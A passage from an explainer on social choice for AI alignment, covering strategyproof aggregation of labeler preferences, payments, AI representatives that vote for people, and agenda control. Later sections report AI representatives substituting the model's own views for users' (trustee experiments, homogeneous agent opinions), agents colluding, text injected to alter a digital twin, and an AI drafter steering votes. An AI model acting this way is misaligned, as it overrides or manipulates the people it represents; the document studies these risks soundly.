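To do better than 1/N, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that a developer can set the average amount of each feature independently, anywhere within a fixed range. The possible combinations then fill a box, or *hyperrectangle*. This assumption excludes the examples behind the 1/N limit, where choosing more of one response meant choosing less of the others.

Their algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has five steps. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes the recorded labels most probable.)

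1. Calculate the MLE of each labeler's weights from her labels.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights she labeled by. More labels make the region smaller.
3. Pick one list of weights from each region, and take the median separately for each feature. Repeat this for every possible pick to get a set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy, meaning each way for the model to respond, by its utility under the least favourable of these medians.
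5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The pessimism in step 4 keeps the algorithm from favouring a policy just because the labels say little about it.

With unlimited labels, each region shrinks to a point and there is only one median. If every feature can range from −1 to 1, the best policy sets a feature to 1 when its median weight is positive and to −1 when it is negative. With an odd number of labelers and no zero weights, the median has the same sign as the majority's weights, so the algorithm sets each feature by majority vote.

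This makes honesty a dominant strategy. A labeler who wants more technical detail can only hurt herself by claiming to want less, and claiming to want it ten times as much makes no difference. In the previous section, one labeler out of eleven destroyed almost all the group's welfare by claiming a weight of 10 on bullet points. Under the median, her claim would have no effect, because the other ten all give bullet points a weight of 0.

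When labels are limited, the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a labeler can gain at most about

κ · √(d/L)

by lying, where d is the number of features and L is the number of labels she gives. The factor κ is larger when her comparisons tell developers less about some of the policies they might choose. To halve the possible gain, she needs to supply four times as many labels.

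A labeler can still gain a little by exaggerating a weak preference for a feature, because an estimation error could otherwise turn it into an apparent dislike. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that this exaggeration doesn't weaken their welfare guarantee, because it makes the sign of her weight on the feature easier to estimate correctly.

The welfare guarantee limits the average loss per labeler to roughly

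√(d/N) + N · √(d/L),

if the comparisons cover the best policy well. The second term grows with the number of labelers. If that number doubles, each labeler has to supply four times as many labels to keep the term the same, so the project needs eight times as many labels in total.

The first term is supposed to shrink as more labelers join, because the median of their weights approaches the mean. This works for a symmetrical population but not for a lopsided one. In the college admissions example from the fifth section, the mean value of the information about Pell Grants is 3.2 but the median is −1, and adding labelers won't close the gap. The algorithm would leave the information out, although including it would raise total welfare. In the proof, a large gap between median and mean becomes less likely as labelers join, but that isn't true here because four in five users are below the mean.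 This problem affects only the welfare guarantee, and honesty remains approximately dominant.

The hyperrectangle assumption is a bigger weakness, because real responses involve trade-offs. In a short answer, for example, more technical detail usually leaves less room for plain explanation. Suppose the model can give only the two responses from the previous section. Response a has features (1/2, 1/2) for detail and plain language, and response b has (3/4, 0). Three labelers have these weights:

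| | Detail | Plain language |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Labeler 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Labeler 3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Median | 0.6 | 0.4 |

With these medians, a scores 0.5 and b scores 0.45, so a wins. Labeler 1 prefers b, which is worth 0.75 to her, to a, which is worth 0.7. If she claims to be indifferent to plain language, its median weight drops to 0.1. The score of a then falls to 0.35, and b wins. The median stops her from exaggerating without limit, but she can still gain by lying about one feature when the features are bundled.

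### Menus and votes on each query

Wojtowicz and colleagues begin by describing every strategyproof method. Each person can be thought of as facing a menu of possible outcomes that depends only on the other people's reports. A method is strategyproof if and only if it always gives each person her favourite outcome from her menu.

If a method works this way, a lie can only replace someone's favourite with another item on the same menu, so it can't help her. Conversely, if a method is strategyproof, we can take her menu to be everything she could get by changing her report. An honest report must already get her the best item on it, or she would gain by lying.

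The thermostat in the third section is an example. Four people want 18, 19, 21 and 22 degrees, and a fifth wants 26. Under the median rule, the fifth person's menu runs from 19 to 21 degrees whatever she reports, and she gets 21, the closest to her ideal.

Designers can use the lemma to test a method for honesty, but it doesn't show how to build a useful one. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore turn to a simpler family of methods, called *voting by issues*. Each query is again a choice between two responses, and the method records only which one each person prefers, not how strongly. It then applies any rule that follows unanimous votes and under which an extra vote for a response never makes that response less likely.

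Each person's utility is a weighted sum of features, so her total is a sum over separate queries. On each query, she does best to vote for the response she prefers, and that vote doesn't affect the other queries. An honest report therefore gives her the best result she can get on every query. The lie about plain language from the last example no longer works, because it relied on changing one weight that the method then used for every comparison.

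This family includes a majority vote on each query and a random dictatorship that draws a new person for each query. The three flatmates in the third section show how much the choice can matter. Majority votes leave each of them with 0, although each would gain 1 if they bought everything. If a randomly drawn flatmate decides on each purchase, each purchase goes ahead a third of the time, and everyone gains 1/3 on average.

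### One model instead of many

One could build a random dictatorship by training a separate model for each person and choosing one at random for every query. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can usually replace them all. It sets its answer probabilities so that its answers contain, on average, the same amount of each feature as answers from the randomly chosen models. Since people's utilities depend only on those amounts, each person gets the same average utility as they would from the random draw.

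If the random draw is too one-sided, no exact replacement exists, but developers can get as close to one as they like. For example, if everybody agrees on every query, a Bradley–Terry model would need infinitely large weights to be certain of every answer.

The developers must fix each person's probability of being drawn before they see any reports, because otherwise a person might lie to raise her probability. She doesn't need to know what it is, because honesty is best for her whatever its value.

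Ordinary RLHF comes close to the random dictatorship when labelers' honest answers are consistent. Under ordinary RLHF, labelers whose honest answers are noisy can gain influence by acting more certain than they are. The random dictatorship avoids this by using only the direction of each preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the gap between the two methods' average outcomes shrinks exponentially as honest labels become more consistent, provided each labeler supplies the same share of the labels on every query.

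Like ordinary RLHF, the single model matches the random draw only on average, not on each query. Developers also can't push the model further towards its highest scores without changing the rule, and the previous section showed that lying can then become advantageous again.

The conditions on features and queries from the fifth section apply here too. The proof also assumes that a person's report reveals her preference on every query. It doesn't cover errors in estimating preferences from a limited number of labels, which the pessimistic median was designed to handle.

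### Two different worst cases

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that random dictatorship has unbounded distortion. Unless social welfare counts only one person, random dictatorship achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare under some preferences. This result can't be compared directly with the 1/N limit, because the two measure utility from different starting points.

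Suppose one person values response a at 10 and response b at 0, while nine people value b at 1 and a at 0. Response a gives a total of 10 and response b gives 9. A random dictatorship picks response a 10% of the time, so its expected total is 9.1, or 91% of the maximum.

Wojtowicz and colleagues instead measure utility relative to a coin toss between the two responses, which gives a total of 9.5 here. On their scale, response a is worth 0.5 and the random dictatorship is worth −0.4. The preferences are the same and the random dictatorship still falls short by 0.9, but the ratio looks terrible because the best total is now close to zero.

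The 1/N proof uses only utilities of zero or more. With such utilities, a random dictatorship that gives everyone the same chance always achieves at least 1/N of the best welfare, because each person gets her favourite with probability 1/N and no response can give her more than her favourite does. This is the best guarantee the limit allows. When utilities can be negative, gains and losses can nearly cancel, so no such guarantee is possible.

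The size of the loss is more informative than the ratio when there is no natural zero. Wojtowicz and colleagues bound this loss by how much people's weights differ from the group's average, so the loss from random dictatorship is small when people want similar things.

### What happens with real preferences?

Random dictatorship does worst when a small group has a very strong preference that most people weakly oppose. Wojtowicz and colleagues looked at how much welfare the method would lose in four datasets of real choices about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, trolley problems and chatbot responses. They described the options in each dataset with 5 to 20 features and used each participant's choices to estimate the weight she gave each feature.

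Random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare, because the worst-case pattern didn't arise in any of the four datasets. In the kidney and food datasets, people's preferences mostly had the same direction but differed in strength. In the trolley-problem and chatbot-response datasets, people disagreed about direction. The loss was smaller in datasets where the average majority was larger.

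When the researchers made people's choices highly consistent, random dictatorship also spread welfare more evenly than the other methods they compared. But random dictatorship, ordinary RLHF and the welfare-maximising model each left some people in the chatbot dataset worse off than a coin toss would have.

A developer could forbid such harm by requiring that everyone do at least as well as under a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise welfare subject to a minimum like this, and they found that average welfare fell as they raised the minimum. Their method gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. They don't prove that the method is strategyproof, and the extra weight may give people a reason to appear worse off than they are.

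The participants had no reason to game any of these methods. The results therefore show how much people would have lost by being honest in four settings, but not whether strategic people would recognise that honesty was best and act on it.

### Paying for influence over a model

Payments can make honesty a dominant strategy while still taking into account how strongly people feel. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite several proposals from 2024 that use payments to encourage honest reports, often by extending the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. In one of these, by Haoran Sun and colleagues, participants supply reward models.

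VCG fits the usual training objective well. The developer chooses a model π that maximises

V₁(π) + … + V_N(π) − D(π)/k,

where Vᵢ(π) is the average value that participant i reports for the model's answers, D(π) measures how far the model has moved from its original behaviour, and k again measures how hard the developer pushes towards high scores. D acts like an extra participant who always wants the original model.

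As in the third section, each participant pays for the loss she causes everyone else, a group that now includes this extra participant. Honesty is a dominant strategy for the same reason as before.

For example, suppose two companies share a model that starts out equally likely to answer formally or casually. The first company values a formal answer at 2, the second values a casual answer at 1, and each values the other style at 0. With k = 1 and honest reports, the trained model answers formally 73% of the time, which is worth 1.46 to the first company. The rest of the objective could have reached 0.62 without the first company but is now 0.16, so the company pays the difference of 0.46 and keeps 1.00. If it claims that formal answers are worth 4, the model answers formally 95% of the time. The company's true value rises to 1.91, but its payment rises to 1.08, so it keeps only 0.83.

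To calculate each participant's charge, the developer must work out which model it would have trained without that participant. Doing this directly takes eleven training runs for ten participants. The guarantee also requires each run to find the true maximum. If training stops short, a participant may gain from a false report that leads training to a better model. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that payments are often impractical in real applications. The problems with wealth and collusion from the third section also remain.

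Payments can't make honesty the best strategy under every training goal, either. An and Du describe the general condition a goal must meet, *cyclic monotonicity*, which the economist Jean-Charles Rochet proved in 1987. It concerns the different reports one participant could make while the other participants' reports stay fixed. If any group of people who would honestly make those reports passed their outcomes around in a circle, the total value of the outcomes to them must not rise. If it did, payments wouldn't help, because they would cancel out around the circle and at least one person would still gain by making someone else's report.

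A rule that maximises the utility of the worst-off person fails this condition. Suppose the first person values A at 3 and B at 6. If the second person values A at 10 and B at 7, the rule picks B, because the worst-off person then gets 6 instead of 3. If the second person values A at 2 and B at 0, the rule picks A, because the worst-off person then gets 2 instead of 0. To stop the second person from reporting 2 and 0 when their true values are 10 and 7, A has to cost them at least 3 more than B. But if their true values are 2 and 0, they will pay at most 2 more for A, so no price works.

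Developers could also train a neural network to set the payments. An and Du describe auction research in which the training penalises *regret*, the most that a participant could gain by lying:

regret = (her utility from the best lie) − (her utility from honesty).

The program has to search for the best lie, and a weak search may miss it. Participants then seem to have nothing to gain by lying during training, but the mechanism fails when someone searches harder or when the participants differ from those it was trained on. Other designs build Rochet's condition into the network's structure, which gives a firmer guarantee but allows fewer kinds of mechanism. Researchers have also begun to verify trained auction networks, so far in restricted settings.

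VCG payments also assume that participants care what the model does. A company that plans to use the model does care, but a paid labeler who never uses it has no more reason to answer carefully than to lie.

Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan reward labelers with influence instead of money. As Kleine Buening and colleagues describe it, the method tries to identify the most accurate labeler over time and adjusts each labeler's weight to encourage truthful answers. This makes sense when some answers are more accurate than others, as when labelers check a calculation. It doesn't help a family choose between a holiday at the beach and one in the mountains, because neither preference is more accurate than the other.

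## What changes when AI agents vote on people's behalf?

In the last three sections, one AI system learned from several people and then acted for all of them. A group can also give each person an *AI representative*, an agent that votes or deliberates in her place. The group still needs a voting rule, but each person now has to decide what to tell her representative.

The revelation principle relied on a proxy of this kind, a program that takes someone's true preferences and misreports them when that helps her. Suppose the seven colleagues vote by plurality and each has a representative. The C voter truthfully tells her representative that she ranks C, B, A. It calculates that A and B have three votes each, so it votes for B, and B wins. She has no reason to lie to her representative, even though the ballot it casts is false.

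This only works if the representative pursues her aims and estimates the other votes well. The outcome also depends on how the other representatives respond to it.

### When it pays to mislead your own representative

A representative can be wrong about the other voters. If the C voter's representative wrongly expects the close race to be between B and C, it votes for C, and A wins.

If she knows her office better than the software does, she can prevent this by claiming that B is her favourite. A designer can remove this reason to lie by letting her enter her forecast separately from her preferences.

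A representative can also shift its owner's reported preference towards a default. In the earlier example, five people want 18, 19, 21, 22 and 26 degrees. Under the median rule they get 21, and nobody gains by lying. If each person instead has a representative that reports a temperature halfway between its owner's stated ideal and 20 degrees, the reports become 19, 19.5, 20.5, 21 and 23, and the room is set to 20.5. The person who wants 21 can then get it by telling her representative 22. The procedure as a whole is therefore not strategyproof, even though the voting rule still is.

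Even a representative that makes no mistakes can give its owner a reason to lie. Suppose the colleagues use the Borda count, the three representatives on each side act alike, and the C voter's representative is honest.

| | B voters' side ranks honestly | B voters' side puts A last |
|---|---|---|
| A voters' side ranks honestly | B wins | B wins |
| A voters' side puts B last | A wins | C wins |

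The B voters' representatives can't improve the result by putting A last. Doing so changes nothing in the first row, and in the second it replaces A, the B voters' second choice, with C, their last choice, so these representatives rank honestly. The A voters' representatives predict this and put B last, and A wins.

But suppose the three B voters all tell their representatives that A is their last choice. The right strategy for those representatives is then to rank A last. If the A voters' representatives know this, they can see that A can no longer win, so they rank honestly to avoid C, and B wins. The B voters gain by lying to software that served them perfectly, because the lie committed it to ranking A last, a threat it would otherwise have dropped. If the A voters' representatives don't notice the threat, C wins and everyone but the C voter gets their last choice.

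Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study this problem in games that software agents play over and over. Each user types in some private information, such as her costs, and her agent learns from experience which actions serve her best. They prove that a user with a dominant strategy in the underlying game can still gain by misreporting to her own agent if she would do better by committing to an action first and letting the other player respond. (The agent also has to accept a wide enough range of reports.)

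In one example, two firms use agents to choose how much to produce, and the price is 1 minus their total output. Each firm's true cost per unit is 1/2, and if both report it honestly, each earns 1/36. If one firm tells its agent that its cost is only 3/8, the agent produces more, the other firm's agent learns to produce less, and the first firm's profit rises to 1/32. When both firms misreport, they end up claiming costs of 2/5 and each earns 1/50, less than if both had been honest.

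Kolumbus and Nisan also found that users of learning agents gain by misreporting their values to those agents in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid and bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. In first-price auctions, which aren't strategyproof, users prefer to be honest with their agents. So even under a strategyproof rule, honesty may no longer be the best strategy for people who act through agents that learn by trial and error. A representative that passes on its owner's report unchanged to a strategyproof rule avoids this problem.

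### How much to tell it

People can also mislead a representative by leaving things out, and they have an innocent reason to do so, because explaining what you want takes time. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model two people, Alice and Bob, who are planning a weekend activity. Each has an ideal point θ on a line, say from quiet to sociable. The AI starts with a default μ, its guess about people in general. Each person chooses a level of revelation α between 0 and 1, and on average her representative then expresses the preference

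λ(α)·θ + (1 − λ(α))·μ,

where λ rises from 0 to 1 as she reveals more. The decision is the mean of what the two representatives express. Each person wants to minimise

(θ − decision)² + c(α),

where c is the cost of explaining herself. Full revelation would cost an infinite amount, so nobody chooses it.

Chen and colleagues run their simulations with λ(α) = α and a cost proportional to −ln(1 − α). The table gives the equilibrium for three pairs of ideals when the default is 0 and the cost is exactly −ln(1 − α). The last column gives the mean of the true ideals, which is the outcome the two people would get by deciding in person.

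| Alice's ideal | Bob's ideal | Alice reveals | Bob reveals | Decision | Decision in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 67% | 67% | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −3 | 89% | 89% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 81% | 0% | 1.22 | 2.25 |

When Alice and Bob want the same thing, each relies partly on the other to explain it, so the decision falls short of what both want. When they want opposite things, each reveals more to stop the other from pulling the decision away. Chen and colleagues prove that this holds generally for people equally far from the default. In the second row, the decision is 0, as it would be if neither had revealed anything, but each incurs a cost of 2.2 to cancel out the other's influence.

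In the third row, Bob reveals nothing, yet the decision is only 0.28 from his ideal, compared with 0.75 in person. This happens because Alice's representative expresses a diluted version of her preference that happens to be close to his. The decision is 1.78 from Alice's ideal.

If the pair take part in person, they get the mean of their true ideals, which already minimises their total squared distance, so representatives can never reduce it further. Representatives can still be worthwhile if taking part in person is burdensome enough. In the first row, each person loses 1 from the imperfect decision and 1.1 from explaining herself, so representatives are better if each would lose more than 2.1 from taking part in person.

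The model lets people withhold information but not lie, and it takes the mean, which rewards exaggeration. In the first row, if Alice could lie as easily as tell the truth, she could claim an ideal of 6, and the decision would be exactly 3. Chen and colleagues test the model only in numerical simulations, so we don't know whether people would behave this way with a real language model.

### Delegates and trustees

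So far the representative has tried to serve the preferences its owner states. Political theorists call such a representative a *delegate* and contrast it with a *trustee*, who follows their own judgment of what is best for the people they represent. In 1774 Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that their representative would betray them if he gave up his judgment for their opinion.

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles. GPT-4o wrote biographies for 100 fictional Americans, and four language models voted for them on policy proposals. As delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote. As trustees, they estimated how well each person would fare in the short and long term after a yes or a no vote. A formula then combined the estimates:

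utility of a vote = α × (short-term utility) + (1 − α) × (long-term utility).

The choice of α can decide the vote. Suppose a model scores "yes" at 40 in the short term and 80 in the long term, and "no" at 60 and 50. With α = 0.8, "no" wins by 58 to 48. With α = 0.2, "yes" wins by 72 to 52. (Fulay and colleagues also tried a version with six five-year periods.)

They first asked each model for its own view of every proposal, without a biography. On contested issues such as immigration, the votes of long-term trustees moved towards the model's own view. With GPT-4o, agreement with that view rose from 63% as a delegate to 83% as a trustee, and the other three models rose by 11 to 15 percentage points. Across the models, the change was much larger for some groups than for others:

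| Fictional voters | Agreement as delegate | Agreement as trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Trustees also moved towards the experts on issues where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions. Fulay and colleagues count this as a benefit. But the models' own view matched the experts' on all of those issues, so the votes may have moved for the same reason as on immigration. The experiment doesn't show whether the models used good judgment or reverted to their default. The voters were also fictional, so nobody could check whether the votes served them.

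People have less reason to be honest with an agent that acts as a trustee. A Republican who expects her agent to overrule her on immigration has a reason to overstate her views or invent a personal stake in the issue, much as the person who wanted 21 degrees asked for 22. She has less reason to do this with a delegate, which takes its aims from her. But a delegate can still cast an insincere ballot, voting for her second choice if that serves her aims better.

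### Representatives in use

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website on which AI agents deliberate for people. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. At regular intervals it joins discussions without asking her, if it judges that its notes cover the topic. In each discussion, the agents write opinions for their users, propose statements that the group might agree on, and rank all the proposals. The site chooses the winner with the Schulze method, which compares every pair of statements by majority and picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. At the time of the report, the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents.

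Agents wrote more similar opinions on their own than after interviewing the user about the topic. The average similarity was 0.745 without an interview and 0.649 with one, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same phrase. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar (0.747). Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive.

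The agents' lack of diversity suggests that they partly express the language model's view instead of the user's. But only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may differ from those who don't. *LLM Voting* (2024) found a similar lack of diversity when language models voted on which public projects to fund. Giving the models personas brought their preferences closer to people's on some topics but made them more self-interested than the human voters.

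Low and colleagues worried that agents that both write and rank proposals would write to win rather than represent their users. They compared the site's method with nine others in ten deliberations. Two language models acted as judges, comparing the site's statement with one that a single model had written from all the opinions. One judge preferred the site's statement in 62% of the clear comparisons, and the other in 93%. Methods that separated writing from ranking did worse. The judges worked from the agents' notes and opinions, so if the notes misrepresent a user, the scores won't show it.

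Users can correct anything their agent submits, and a weekly email shows them something it did that may misrepresent them. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents, only eight had ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many errors could go unnoticed if most people never check what their agent submitted.

Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose using representatives in company votes. Many people own shares through mutual funds, whose managers vote for them. When Vanguard, a large fund company, let investors choose a voting policy in a pilot, only 2% of those eligible took part. Under the proposal, a language model would estimate the probability πᵢ that investor i would approve a resolution. The fund would then add up

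v₁π₁ + v₂π₂ + … + vₙπₙ,

where vᵢ is the investor's share of the fund. The fund could vote with the majority or split its votes in proportion.

The proposal lets the fund choose whether to round each investor's probability of approval to a yes or a no before adding them up. Suppose three investors hold 40%, 35% and 25% of a fund, and their probabilities of approval are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. Weighted by their holdings, support is 60% without rounding and 40% with it, so rounding changes a majority in favor to a majority against.

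The choice also affects investors' incentive to be honest. With rounding and a majority decision, each investor casts an ordinary vote between two options, and she does best by making sure her representative gets her answer right. Without rounding, the second investor can block the resolution by convincing her representative that she is certain to oppose it, which lowers support to 46%. If the 0.4 reflected a mild preference, she has gained by exaggerating it, as the labelers did in the sixth section.

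Fulay and colleagues have not yet tried the system with investors. They want representatives to explain their votes so that investors can correct them, but experience with Habermolt suggests that few investors would do so. They also call such representatives "incorruptible", which is too strong. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) warns that attackers could write text that changes how a citizen's digital twin behaves, and so change the collective outcome.

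### Do language models vote strategically?

There is little direct evidence on whether a language model that knows how everyone else is voting can find a false ballot that gets a better result than an honest one. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) designed a test in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* but reported no results from language models. They also found no peer-reviewed study that had measured this.

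Their test has 600 elections across five voting rules, each with five voters and three to five options. The model gets a true ranking of the options, the voting rule, the tie-break and the other four ballots. There are at most 120 possible ballots, so a program can try them all to check whether a dishonest one would help. One would in exactly half the elections. The prompt has four versions: one asks the model to vote sincerely, one tells it to get the best result it can, one reminds it that honest voting matters, and one casts it as an expert in voting theory.

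Scoring a program both on elections where a lie can help and on elections where none can separates skill from a tendency to vote insincerely. A skilled strategist would find a profitable lie in every election that has one and vote honestly in all the others. A program that picks ballots at random finds a profitable lie in 22% of the elections that have one, and submits a false ballot in 93% of the elections where no lie can help.

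Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues also describe a study by Wesley Holliday, Alexander Kristoffersen and Eric Pacuit, who trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information. The Borda count was comparatively easy for the networks to manipulate, and instant-runoff voting (the Hare rule) was comparatively hard. The Borda count was also easier to manipulate than instant-runoff voting in the simulations in the fourth section.

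Experiments outside voting show that models differ in whether they try to play well and whether they succeed. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested two small Llama models in an auction where bidding your true value is the best strategy. One model bid its true value of 90 in all 30 runs. The other did so in only one winning bid out of 30, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. An owner could rely on only one of the models to use the best strategy, even though the auction was strategyproof for both.

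*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested eight models as advisers whose interests differed from those of the person they advised. In the standard theory of this game, the adviser stays vague and reveals only a range that contains the truth. Without help, the models instead added a constant bias to the true number, which the person could easily subtract. When the researchers told them how many ranges to use, the reasoning models could work out the right ranges, but the other models never could. However, vagueness left the adviser worse off in 29 of 32 conditions, so the experiment doesn't show what the models would do when misleading someone would benefit them.

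These results don't show how often a representative would cast a strategic ballot without being told to. In small elections, even a language model that can't work out a strategic ballot itself could call an ordinary program that tries every ballot, as the researchers' program did.

### If everyone has a skilled strategist

When AI agents can find a good lie without effort, a voting rule can no longer rely on voters being too busy or too confused to look for one. The effect depends on the rule. Under plurality, representatives skilled at strategic voting elect B, the Condorcet winner, for the seven colleagues, whereas sincere ones elect A. Under the Borda count, skilled representatives can elect A, B or C, depending on what each side expects the other to do.

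Being able to compute a best reply doesn't determine those expectations. In the first section, we found an equilibrium of the Borda game in which two of the three A voters lie and the third is honest. If the three voters' agents run the same software on the same information, they will all make the same choice unless they randomise or agree on who does what. Similar software could therefore make a group's votes easier to predict, but also cause its agents to make mistakes at the same time.

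Representatives could talk to one another and agree on their roles, which a busy group of people might never do. This would help the A and B voters avoid C. It would also make collusion easy, even under a strategyproof rule. The two people who inflated their bids under VCG in the third section could have their agents arrange it in seconds. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) note in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that models of mixed groups of people and AI usually assume that the artificial agents are independent, although agents with the same owner may act together.

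Consulting other agents before deciding for a person also exposes a representative to their influence. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) reports that social pressure from those agents can distort the decision.

Giving everyone a free AI agent to vote for them could make voting fairer by removing the advantage that older and richer voters seem to get from voting more strategically. If the best agents are expensive, or if only some people use one, that advantage could grow. In a large electorate, the advantage matters little for any single person, but it matters for a large group whose agents coordinate.

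### Should a representative always vote sincerely?

A group could avoid much of this by requiring every representative to submit its owner's true ranking. The ballots would then show what people want, which matters if the group will use them again. Sincere ballots would also keep the two sides from electing C by each ranking its rival last.

Sincere ballots are also easier to check. An owner can quickly compare a sincere ballot with her own preferences. To check a strategic one, she has to judge a forecast of everyone else's votes, and she may not be able to tell a clever compromise from a mistake or the model's own opinion. Since so few Habermolt users corrected anything, owners would probably catch even less if checking took more effort.

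The main objection is that the requirement binds the software and not its owner. A representative that always submits the ranking it receives only delivers a ballot, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to what owners tell their representatives. An owner who could gain from a false ranking can ask another AI system which one to give. The requirement then puts people who are honest with their representatives at a disadvantage to those willing to lie, who can still vote strategically.

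Requiring representatives to vote sincerely can also produce worse results, as when sincere representatives elect A under plurality. Under approval voting, the requirement is unclear because a voter can have several honest ballots. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues had to choose a cut-off for their test, and they count approving the top half of the options as sincere.

The conflict disappears under rules that make a sincere ballot the best one, such as majority vote between two options or choosing the median when preferences are single-peaked. Under other rules, it makes more sense to build the compromise into the rule than to leave it to competing representatives. If the colleagues' representatives all submit sincere rankings and the assistant picks the Condorcet winner, B wins. No colleague in this example could get a better result by lying alone, but the three A voters could create a cycle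 by all ranking B last, and the outcome would then depend on how the assistant resolves the cycle.

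## Who controls the ballot, the electorate and the count?

A strategyproof rule prevents voters from gaining by lying, but only if the options and voters are fixed and someone applies the rule as announced. Whoever writes the ballot, admits the voters or counts the votes can often change the result even when everyone votes honestly. When several people share an AI agent, the agent may do all three jobs.

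### The order of the votes

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Suppose a chair holds a vote between two options, then puts the winner against the third.

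| First vote | Joins in the second vote | Winner if voters are sincere | Winner if voters are strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | C | B |
| A against C | B | B | A |
| B against C | A | A | C |

Sincere voters elect whichever option joins last. Strategic voters look ahead to the second vote, as in the fourth section, which changes every result in the table. Each option still wins under one of the three orders, so a chair who knows whether the voters are sincere or strategic can pick an order that elects any of them. The chair has this power only because there is no Condorcet winner.

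### Leading a majority anywhere

With three fixed options, the chair can choose among at most three outcomes. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) showed that when options vary along two or more dimensions, a series of majority votes can lead to almost any outcome.

Suppose three colleagues are choosing the style of their assistant's reports on two scales from 0 to 100, formality and detail. Ann's ideal is (30, 30), Ben's is (70, 30) and Cat's is (30, 70), and each prefers whichever setting is closer to their ideal. The assistant starts at (40, 40) and proposes one new setting at a time. The colleagues adopt each proposal if a majority prefers it to the current setting.

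| Setting | Ann's distance | Ben's distance | Cat's distance | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (40, 40) | 14.1 | 31.6 | 31.6 | starting point |
| (59, 59) | 41.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 | Ben, Cat |
| (59, 2) | 40.3 | 30.1 | 73.9 | Ann, Ben |
| (2, 2) | 39.6 | 73.5 | 73.5 | Ann, Cat |
| (97, 97) | 94.8 | 72.2 | 72.2 | Ben, Cat |

Every proposal passes by 2 to 1. After four votes, the colleagues have a setting that all three like much less than the one they started with.

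Each proposal lies just short of the current setting's mirror image across the straight line through two people's ideal points. The mirror image is exactly as far from each of those ideal points as the current setting is, so a proposal just short of it leaves both people slightly better off, however much the third person loses.

*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to preferences that don't depend on distance. The result holds unless some option is unbeaten, which almost never happens in two or more dimensions. On a single scale with single-peaked preferences, no option beats the median, so the chair can't lead the group away from it.

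Real chairs have less power than this suggests. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) point out in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that to control the outcome, the chair has to know everybody's preferences, and voters have to act on tiny differences. In the first vote, for example, Ben abandons (40, 40) to get 0.6 points closer to his ideal. The voters also have to vote sincerely, or be unable to see which proposals come next. And under normal Anglo-American parliamentary procedure, the last vote includes the existing arrangement. Under that rule, (97, 97) would lose to (40, 40) by 3 to 0.

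The number of votes the chair needs depends on how the ideal points are arranged. A median line has at most half of the ideal points on each side. The *yolk* is the smallest circle that meets every median line. A single vote can increase the outcome's distance from the yolk's centre by at most the yolk's diameter. That diameter is about 23 points here, so the assistant needs at least four votes to reach (97, 97). If the yolk were a tenth as wide, the assistant would need at least 33.

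An AI that drafts the options may escape some of these limits. It may already have learned what each principal wants, and it can write another compromise in seconds. If it keeps asking the principals to vote on whether each new draft is better than the last, the voting has no fixed end. The group could end up with something very different from the original draft, even if the assistant wasn't aiming for a particular outcome and only proposed whatever would win the next vote. Principals can guard against this by limiting the number of rounds and ending with a vote between the final draft and the original.

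### Copies and spoilers

Whoever drafts the options can also change the winner by adding an option that loses. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group choosing between two restaurants, where 52% prefer the Chinese one and 48% the Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. If its supporters split evenly, each floor gets 26% of a plurality vote, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%.

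Adding a copy of an option hurts that option under plurality but can help it under the Borda count, as when adding navy made blue beat red in the fifth section. A rule is *independent of clones* if adding a copy never changes whether one of the other options wins, or which one.

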